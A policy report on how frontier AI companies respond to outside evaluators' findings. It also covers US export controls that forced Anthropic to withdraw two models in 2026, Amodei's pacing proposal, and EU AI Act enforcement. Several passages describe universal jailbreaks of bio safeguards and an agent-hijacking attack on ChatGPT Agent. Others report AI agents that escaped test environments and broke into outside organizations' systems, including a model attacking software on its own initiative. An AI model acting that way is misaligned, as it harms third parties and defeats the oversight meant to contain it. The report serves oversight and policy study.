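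The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance, which made it harder to choose criteria that gave the most striking result. They then looked for a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A mitigation counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the outside finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings had such a response.

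The Belfer Center study also checked all 211 adverse findings for effects on public policy. It documented some uptake for 40 of them (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

### Repairs that companies made public

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case that can illustrate the categories, though the classification is this report's and not the researchers' own. In May 2025 UK AISI began testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products to cause biological harm. It found several universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a safeguard that work for many different dangerous requests.

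If UK AISI had published this result, it would have been one of the 1,120 findings. It would also have been one of the 211, because it is adverse, comes from tests and concerns an identifiable company whose safety framework covers biological dangers. It would probably have met the criteria for significant risk too. OpenAI then strengthened its monitoring system and tested it against the same jailbreaks. It described this work publicly and credited UK AISI, so the finding would have counted as answered. If OpenAI had made the same repair but announced only that it had "improved monitoring", the finding would have been one of the 154.

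UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses during this work, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing its products, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and it set off many warnings while developing one. OpenAI would probably have banned the account of an ordinary attacker who set off as many.

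OpenAI responded even faster to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AISI's American counterpart. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when it combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

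Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's usual methods of detection. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. Blocking only that attack might have left similar weaknesses open. Anthropic did not describe the new structure, so readers cannot judge how well it works.

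The two companies published these accounts on the same day and chose which cases to include. UK AISI welcomed both posts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and confirmed that it helps the two companies find and repair flaws. The cases show that companies can respond quickly and give credit when they want to, but give little evidence of how often companies do so.

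### What companies may have repaired without saying so

Companies gave an adequate public response to 25 of the significant findings (14%), but the study doesn't show how many of the other 154 they repaired silently. If they repaired half of those, they would have dealt with 57% of the significant findings. If they repaired all of them, the figure would be 100%. The true figure could also be lower than 14%, because a company can announce a repair that doesn't work.

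Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep quiet. Describing a repaired flaw may help attackers find the next one. A company may also train a new model to behave better for many reasons at once, so it could not honestly credit one outside report. When companies do mention outside testers, they are often too vague for the study to count the mention. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that system cards frequently refer to third-party evaluators only in general terms, and it cites analyses suggesting that the quality of reporting has declined.

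There is evidence that safeguards have improved, whatever the cause. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes experts' attempts to jailbreak two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the later model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. But the strength of safeguards varied between models, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in Computer Weekly that the government works with developers to find and fix such vulnerabilities before systems come into wide use. If so, some fixes are probably never publicly credited to the institute.

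Still, a company that has made an impressive repair has a reason to announce it. Ordinary software companies routinely publish notices of flaws they have fixed and thank the people who found them. If a company announces no repair, that is therefore some evidence, though weak, that it didn't make one.

The definition of a response may also be too strict in some cases. A company that investigated a finding and published good reasons for changing nothing would not have made a mitigation, even though evaluators make mistakes and some findings call for no change. Anthropic's revision of its 2025 sabotage report after METR criticized it would probably not count either, because it changed a document and not a model. The newest reports in the study were only about three months old when it appeared, so companies had little time to design a fix for those problems and write about it.

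Nobody knows which findings are missing from the 449 reports. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, treat anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes it.

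The true figure could be higher or lower than 86% because some findings are missing. The study would miss a success if an assessor found a flaw before release, OpenAI fixed it and neither disclosed it, and would miss a failure if OpenAI left the flaw unfixed and withheld approval.

An unannounced repair is also less useful to everyone outside the company. A hospital that has read about a flaw in its AI system needs to know whether the flaw is still there. Another evaluator could check by repeating the original test on the current version. Doing this for as many of the 154 findings as possible would reveal much more about safety than another search for announcements.

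### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation organizations with established oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. American oversight has examples of each:

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | Federal inspectors work full-time at nuclear power plants |
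| Response | The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer a recommendation from the NTSB, and must give reasons for refusing it |
| Repair | A bank's supervisor can order it to correct an unsafe practice |
| Verification | The Food and Drug Administration checks, often with another inspection, that a factory has corrected violations before it closes a warning letter |
| Follow-up | If an audit firm does not correct weaknesses in its quality controls within 12 months, the PCAOB publishes them |

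The transport example would be the easiest to copy. The NTSB cannot make the Secretary adopt its recommendations, but the Secretary must give a reasoned answer by a set date, and the public can judge that answer. An AI company could accept the same duty by contract without giving evaluators any power over its models.

The PCAOB's rule is useful where secrecy is a problem, because a firm can keep its weaknesses private only by fixing them before a deadline. AI would need a modified version, since publishing a jailbreak that still works would help attackers. If a flaw remained after the deadline, the evaluator could say so and name the company and the type of danger, without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

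*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds the example of European civil aviation, where organizations must report safety incidents and share the information. This would suit AI, because a jailbreak discovered in one company's model may work on a competitor's. But the paper warns that AI changes quickly and that people disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. A developer who trains a model to resist one attack also can't be as sure of the fix as a mechanic who replaces a cracked part, because a slightly different attack may still work or the weakness may return in the next version.

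### Duties to reply and repair

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that a company make a senior employee formally accountable for its response to an embedded evaluator's findings. The company would publish a report stating which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, and then report periodically on its progress. The evaluator would publish at least every quarter and list any recommendations the company had not yet addressed. Casper also co-authored this paper, which appeared two months before the Belfer study, so he already favoured stronger follow-up when the study came out.

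OpenAI has done something similar voluntarily. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the method and recommended improvements. OpenAI changed the training in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

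A promise to adopt a recommendation still needs a deadline and a check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides both. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's engineers cannot explain a change that AI made to their monitoring software, and bars the company from using the new version. The finding names the part of the company responsible and sets a repair deadline. When the engineers think they have fixed the problem, they notify the auditors, who return to examine only that problem. If the repair is good, the audit's status changes to "Remediation Verified" and the company may use the software. Engineers who think the auditor was wrong can appeal to a review board.

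The company's own safety framework would determine which failures were severe and what had to follow from them. This is the weak point, because the company can write the framework to suit itself. It would be better if the evaluator classified each finding and the company had the right to appeal.

Some repairs will have to stay secret. To allow those to be checked as well, Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full findings, including confidential material, to both the company and the public body that oversees evaluators, which could then hold the company to its repairs. The public would get a shorter statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. The oversight body would also need enough expertise to recognize a bad repair.

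The study's 179 significant findings over three and a half years come to about one a week for the whole industry, which weakens the objection companies may raise that answering reports would take time away from fixing models. Empty answers are a more realistic worry. An AI company could answer every finding by saying that it takes safety seriously and has strengthened its safeguards, much as Boston's zoning board repeats the words of the law. Having the original evaluator repeat the test would expose an empty answer more reliably than any rule about what the answer must contain.

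If the flaw is still there, Charnock and colleagues propose taking the matter to the company's board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Particularly serious concerns that remained unresolved would go to a government. A company that refused to act on the evaluator's report and its own board's advice might well refuse a government's advice too, unless the government could restrict the model.

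## United States government control over model releases in 2026

In June 2026, the United States government showed that it could restrict a frontier model, even though no American law required companies to get permission before releasing one. Within a month, it made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of another. Outside evaluators have no comparable power. The government acted without published rules, and by the end of November Anthropic's chief executive was asking Congress to put a formal version of this power into law.

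### An order that rules out licensing

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that this decision rests on classified benchmarks, so a developer may not be able to tell beforehand whether its model is covered.

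Companies can decline the invitation. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new drugs, but the order states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licence or permit. According to an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created one this way, because a president needs authority from a statute to impose such a requirement on private companies, and the order cites none. The analysis predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to turn the programme into a permit system.

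Defence and civilian agencies may give a participating company closer help with its security. In return, the company can expect more probing questions about its model's design, training data and test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper also warns that collecting these details in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

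### The letter of June 12

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different power to send Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells an individual company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. The department had previously used these letters for goods such as Nvidia's AI chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to the service of giving people access to them.

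The letter covered Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied to every foreign national in the world. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so Anthropic needed a licence even for its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

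The rule applied to foreigners, so Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans. But companies seldom know the nationality of their online users, and one mistake could have been a crime. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone the same day.

The Commerce Department restored access to the models in stages. In late June it decided that Anthropic had adequate safeguards against diversion, in which a model reaches someone who should not have it. Lutnick then let a list of approved organizations, their foreign staff, and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which also records Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". A few days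 later he lifted the controls completely. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, address them, and cooperate with the government. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

As far as the public knows, OpenAI received no such letter. On June 26 it confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a few organizations that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". OpenAI had little to challenge in court because it had agreed to a request and the government had issued no order.

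### The legal basis and its limits

The order of June 2 and the letter of June 12 rest on different law. According to *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, the department relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. That section lets officials require a licence when they see an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. This fits Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in which Lutnick names China and Russia as concerns.

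Lutnick applied the section broadly. Its purpose is to keep technology from certain spies, but he applied it to a hospital in Canada and an engineer in San Francisco with a foreign passport. The department could reply that a spy can open an account from Canada as easily as from anywhere else. Nobody challenged this broad use in court before the controls ended.

Export controls are also a poor substitute for a licence to release or train models. They apply when technology reaches a foreigner, so a company could train a dangerous model and let its American staff use it without exporting anything. The regulations generally exempt software that anyone can obtain freely, so the government has the least power over models whose weights are already public. The June controls dealt with who might use Mythos 5, but the model acted on its own initiative when it attacked strangers' software during the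 British test in late July, almost four weeks after the controls had ended.

### Licensing without a code

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the national security law publication *Lawfare*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the new framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion by June 26, and its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

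The case for calling this licensing depends on how the two powers work together. A company about to release a model can refuse to offer the government 30 days of access, but it knows that the Commerce Department can make it withdraw a model overnight, after customers have built products on it. Losing a month is less harmful, so the company asks first, and it will probably agree if officials suggest a smaller release.

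The letter came after Anthropic had released both models, so this was not strictly a licence to release a model. The government was like a health officer who does not license restaurants but may close any of them without notice. Most restaurant owners would soon ask that officer to look at their plans. AI companies likewise have reason to act as if they need a licence, so "de facto" is a fair description, though two episodes in one month are weak evidence of how the government will treat every later model.

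The procedure gave Anthropic much less protection than zoning gives a builder, who can read the zoning code, speak at a hearing, receive written reasons and appeal to a court. The benchmarks that decide which models the order covers are secret. Anthropic got no public hearing, although its senior technical staff went to Washington the following Monday to negotiate. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported his fear of foreign military intelligence. The reports can both be right, because the letter could name a danger without showing that these two models posed it. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description and on reporters.

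Checks inside the government were weak too. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A company can normally appeal an export-control decision to the under secretary, who runs the bureau that made it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the general law that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency actions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but those arguments are harder to win.

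The government's best defence is urgency. A building official can stop work on a dangerous site without waiting for a hearing, and the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, which is less time than many zoning appeals take. Urgency justifies acting before a hearing, but not failing to hold one and give reasons afterwards, when there is time.

The rules were still not public after the emergency had passed. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, and in November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Conner's list of unanswered questions includes which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a company that joins may share its models with other governments. The last question matters to the British testers, who would have needed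 an American licence to examine Mythos 5 while the June letter was in force.

Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the government's approach a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a benchmark loses its value once developers can train on it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review.

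### Amodei's proposal

On November 30, Amodei proposed a five-part federal law that would give the government more power than it used in June, but with a defined procedure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still rejects a general pause, arguing that it is neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the dangers of each frontier model when it starts training the model and when its own staff start using it. Current laws mostly deal with released models.
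2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would wait before using a new model to help develop the next one. The aim is to prevent AI from improving AI faster than people can check the results.
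5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency could hold back a model that crossed a capability threshold before the company had matching safeguards.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a model on January 1, a 90-day wait would keep it out of the company's AI research until April. In the meantime, customers could use the model if it had passed its other tests, and researchers could keep using the previous one. Evaluators would have three months to find a problem before the model began shaping its successor, when a hidden flaw could spread.

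Under the fifth part, for example, the law might set a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. A company whose model crossed it would have to show that thieves could not easily steal the weights, and the agency could stop further training until it did. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for improving its safeguards, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Parekh observes that the second and fifth parts together come close to a licence to train.

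This goes well beyond what Anthropic wanted in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked each developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator to review its tests and risk reports, but left the choice of evaluator to the developer. Amodei, whose company received Lutnick's letter, now also wants the law to set out an administrative process for blocking a model, so that officials do not make arbitrary and secret decisions.

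Anthropic has adopted a milder version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to require, though he calls it an experiment and may lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed the next generation's pretraining by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants a law because the race is so close that a company that waits alone may lose its place.

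The same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay in which they asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before moving to the next level. But Parekh notes that the essay gives government no role and includes no means of enforcement.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", which means that an industry, or its largest firms, gets rules that serve its own interests, often by keeping competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that testing and reporting are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that companies that adapt many small models for business customers cannot.

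The costs partly support his argument. Even the lightest audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost about $300,000, which is 15% of a start-up's $2 million budget but trivial for Anthropic. If the law applied to every model, it would strongly protect the largest companies from smaller competitors.

But Amodei's proposal concerns frontier models, and few start-ups can afford to train one. A law could exempt models below a published capability threshold, so that a firm adapting a small model to read invoices would have no obligations under it. VandeHei and Allen also report that safety advocates say small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a reason to regulate more models, but doing so would make Sacks's problem worse. A capability threshold handles both concerns better than one based on company size, because it would exempt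 the invoice-reading model and still cover a small model that could help make a weapon.

The speed limit is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would hold back whichever company had the best internal model, and in late 2026 that was arguably Anthropic. Capture could more plausibly happen through the details of the law. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, risk reports and a waiting period, so it would have to change less than its rivals to comply with a law modelled on its practices. Legislators should take advice from people who don't work for the companies, and ask what each requirement achieves.

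*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had attacked Amodei's September essay from nearly the opposite direction. Karpf agrees that competition rewards carelessness, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. Anthropic was then telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Sacks's suspicion leads to fewer rules, whereas Karpf's leads to having someone outside the industry write them. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to check his proposal carefully, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

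The existing system also favours large companies. Anthropic could send senior engineers to Washington within three days of receiving the letter. A start-up with eight employees would have struggled to do that, and might not have known whom to call. Published rules cost money to follow, but a small company can at least find out from them what it has to do.

### Competition with China

RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warns that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. A bank in Brazil that lost Fable 5 overnight, for example, has a reason to choose a Chinese model that it can download and keep, even if that model is less capable. This is an argument against sudden, unexplained withdrawals in particular, because a permit system with known rules and deadlines would worry the bank less.

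The speed limit raises a different problem because it would delay every new generation of models. A company that finished three frontier models in a year, with a 90-day wait for each, would go up to nine months of that year without its newest model's help. How much this would slow progress depends on how much better each model is at research than the last.

Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes and accepts this argument in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls. If export controls failed and the American lead shrank to a few weeks, a 90-day wait would be much harder to defend. Congress could allow for this by requiring the agency to review the length of the wait every year.

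### What a lawful permit would need

A permit requirement for frontier models would need an act of Congress. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required Congress to clearly authorize an agency's use of powers of great economic importance, so an agency that stretched an old statute to require permits would risk losing in court. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Parekh notes that a bill would still need the president's signature. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. With those provisions, a weak federal permit would not block stronger state rules or lawsuits.

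The act would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework in which a federal agency, CAISI, must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the deadline passes. Suppose CAISI had enough staff to test 10 models a year and companies produced 15. Five would be released unexamined. If the law instead made companies wait for an answer, those five would be delayed, perhaps for months, by a staffing shortage the companies did not cause. A reasonable compromise would let the agency extend the deadline once, with written reasons, and charge developers enough to pay for the testers it needs.

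Constitutional law may require some of these protections anyway. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that nobody knows whether model weights count as speech, and that a licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. The Supreme Court described such protections in 1965, when it struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and prove there that the film is unprotected. In a closer case in 1999, a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption code gave officials too much discretion, but the court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and never issued another.

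The government can follow a fair procedure even when national security is at stake. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could keep classified evidence secret.

An AI permit could work in the same way. Suppose a developer's model passes the published screen, but the agency's testers then find that a thief could copy its weights through a badly protected server. The agency would send the developer a draft refusal naming the failed requirement and describing the method of attack in a secret annex. Lawyers and engineers with security clearances could dispute the finding before officials who had not done the testing. The public would see the decision and the main reasons, and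 the developer could challenge the decision in a court that could read the annex. In an emergency, the agency could block the model at once and hold the hearing within, say, ten days.

The permit could certify only what an agency can check, such as whether a developer has protected its weights or run the required tests, but not that a model is safe.

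## The European Union's AI Act: a public regulator with power to inspect and fine

A company can release a frontier model in the European Union (EU) without anyone's permission. But since August 2, 2026, the AI Act of 2024 has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to the model, restrict its sale and fine the company. The Commission has to follow a published procedure, unlike the American officials who made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

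The Act divides the checking of AI among companies, private assessors and public authorities. Makers of "high-risk systems", which do a particular job where mistakes can hurt people, mostly check their own products or hire an assessor. The Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of "general-purpose models", which can do many jobs and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### High-risk systems

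The Act lists eight sensitive areas, and under *Article 43* the maker assesses its own system in seven of them, including education, employment and policing. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the maker to verify its own quality management, compare its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it developed the system as those documents describe.

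A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore approve it without an outside audit. New York City would require one for the same software, but only to calculate impact ratios. The EU's requirements are much broader and also cover data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

The eighth area is biometrics, such as software that picks out banned fans in a stadium crowd. If official technical standards exist and the maker has fully followed them, it can still assess itself. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, a firm that an EU country has authorized to certify products. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the notified body to examine the maker's quality management and technical documents, then monitor the quality management. AI in products that already need certification, such as many medical devices, goes through the usual procedure for that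 product, with the Act's requirements added.

The maker of the stadium software may choose any notified body and pays it for the assessment. This gives notified bodies the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's pollution auditors had before the experiment there. If the police plan to use the software, a public authority assesses it instead.

In July 2026 the EU adopted a better arrangement for a small group of systems. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission chooses the notified body when a high-risk system needs an outside assessment and the company built it on its own general-purpose model. The company still pays, but the Commission can drop a notified body that does poor work. This resembles Gujarat's permanent scheme, except that it has no second team to repeat some of the measurements.

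None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The rules for the eight areas were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for certified products a year later. The amending law took effect six days before the first deadline and moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of that law, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments. The EU had appointed inspectors before the standards were finished.

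The delay also lets some products avoid the high-risk rules. If a vendor puts its hiring software on the market in November 2027, the rules will generally not apply to it until the vendor changes the design significantly. Makers of systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if they don't change the design. Once the rules apply, a substantial change to a system requires a new assessment.

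### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the makers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

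A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into detailed commitments. For example, companies that sign it must report serious incidents affecting critical infrastructure to regulators within two days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. The others must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

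The Code requires independent external evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test a model. These evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and good information security, and they must agree to protect the company's secrets. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt from using outside evaluators if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find anyone qualified.

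Suppose a company makes a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. If the new version has a similar design and similar scores on standard tests, a second full evaluation may waste scarce experts' time. But models with similar scores can have different inclinations, as did the two that scored zero in the British tests.

The second exemption could apply often, because so few specialists are available. To use it, a company must start looking for an evaluator early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. However, the company still runs the search, chooses the evaluator and usually pays. The AI Office should ask to see the applications that the company rejected.

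### What audits of large platforms have shown

The EU already has some experience with compulsory audits that companies pay for. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year. The auditor may not sell related services to the company for a year before or after the audit, take a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Companies must publish the audit report, after removing confidential material, and give their reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

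The first reports appeared in late 2024, and several of the largest platforms received a negative opinion. So auditors will sometimes give a paying client an unfavorable opinion, which no auditor in the New York study had done. But a negative opinion doesn't show how many obligations a platform failed, because failing one out of dozens is enough to receive it.

The auditors also lacked a precise standard. For instance, the law requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner but sets no deadline. Auditors often had to use the platform's own definition, so a platform could pass by setting itself an easy target. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions about matters the Commission was already investigating, where readers most needed an independent view.

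Audits under this law have given the public more information about how platforms work. But the Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, came from the Commission's own investigation, which had begun before X's first audit.

### Access to models, withdrawals and fines

For frontier models, the AI Act relies more on the regulator than on private auditors. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the company's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of representatives from EU countries. It can then evaluate the model itself or have the Commission appoint independent experts to do so.

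*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did, which protects their test questions. METR has similar access at Anthropic because Anthropic offered it, whereas a company that refuses the Commission can be fined.

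Finding suitable experts may be harder than getting access. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, or have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. This rule doesn't automatically exclude people such as OpenAI's four embedded assessors. But the Commission will often have to choose between experienced evaluators with recent industry ties and independent ones who have never worked on a frontier model.

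If an evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 lets the Commission tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the company appears to have broken the Act.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The actual fine depends on how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and what the company had promised under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

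A fine of three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. A company might accept that fine to get a few weeks ahead of its rivals, so the power to bar a model from the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can generally read the Commission's evidence in full if they keep it confidential. An American permit system would need a similar procedure. The public has fewer rights, since neither *Article 92* nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation.

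The July amendments also let the AI Office inspect premises, but these powers concern products, such as a chatbot a company has built on its own model. Inspectors can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can do this only at premises in the EU, so they could enter an office in Dublin but not a laboratory in San Francisco. For a frontier model, remote access will usually matter more than inspecting premises.

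### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model gained access to three organizations during Anthropic's testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating both companies.

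Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the office's requests to AI companies covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

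On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organization in the EU. Its spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the Act.

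### Does the Act cover testing?

Some lawyers argue that these incidents are outside the Commission's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (reproduced in Springlex, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*). Andrš notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (*Lawfare*, 2026) that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI never sold that model, the exemption seems to apply.

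In reply, the Commission could point to its view that a company's duties begin with the large pretraining run and continue through all later development, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains. On that view, a company that sells a model must also have managed the risks of testing it. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

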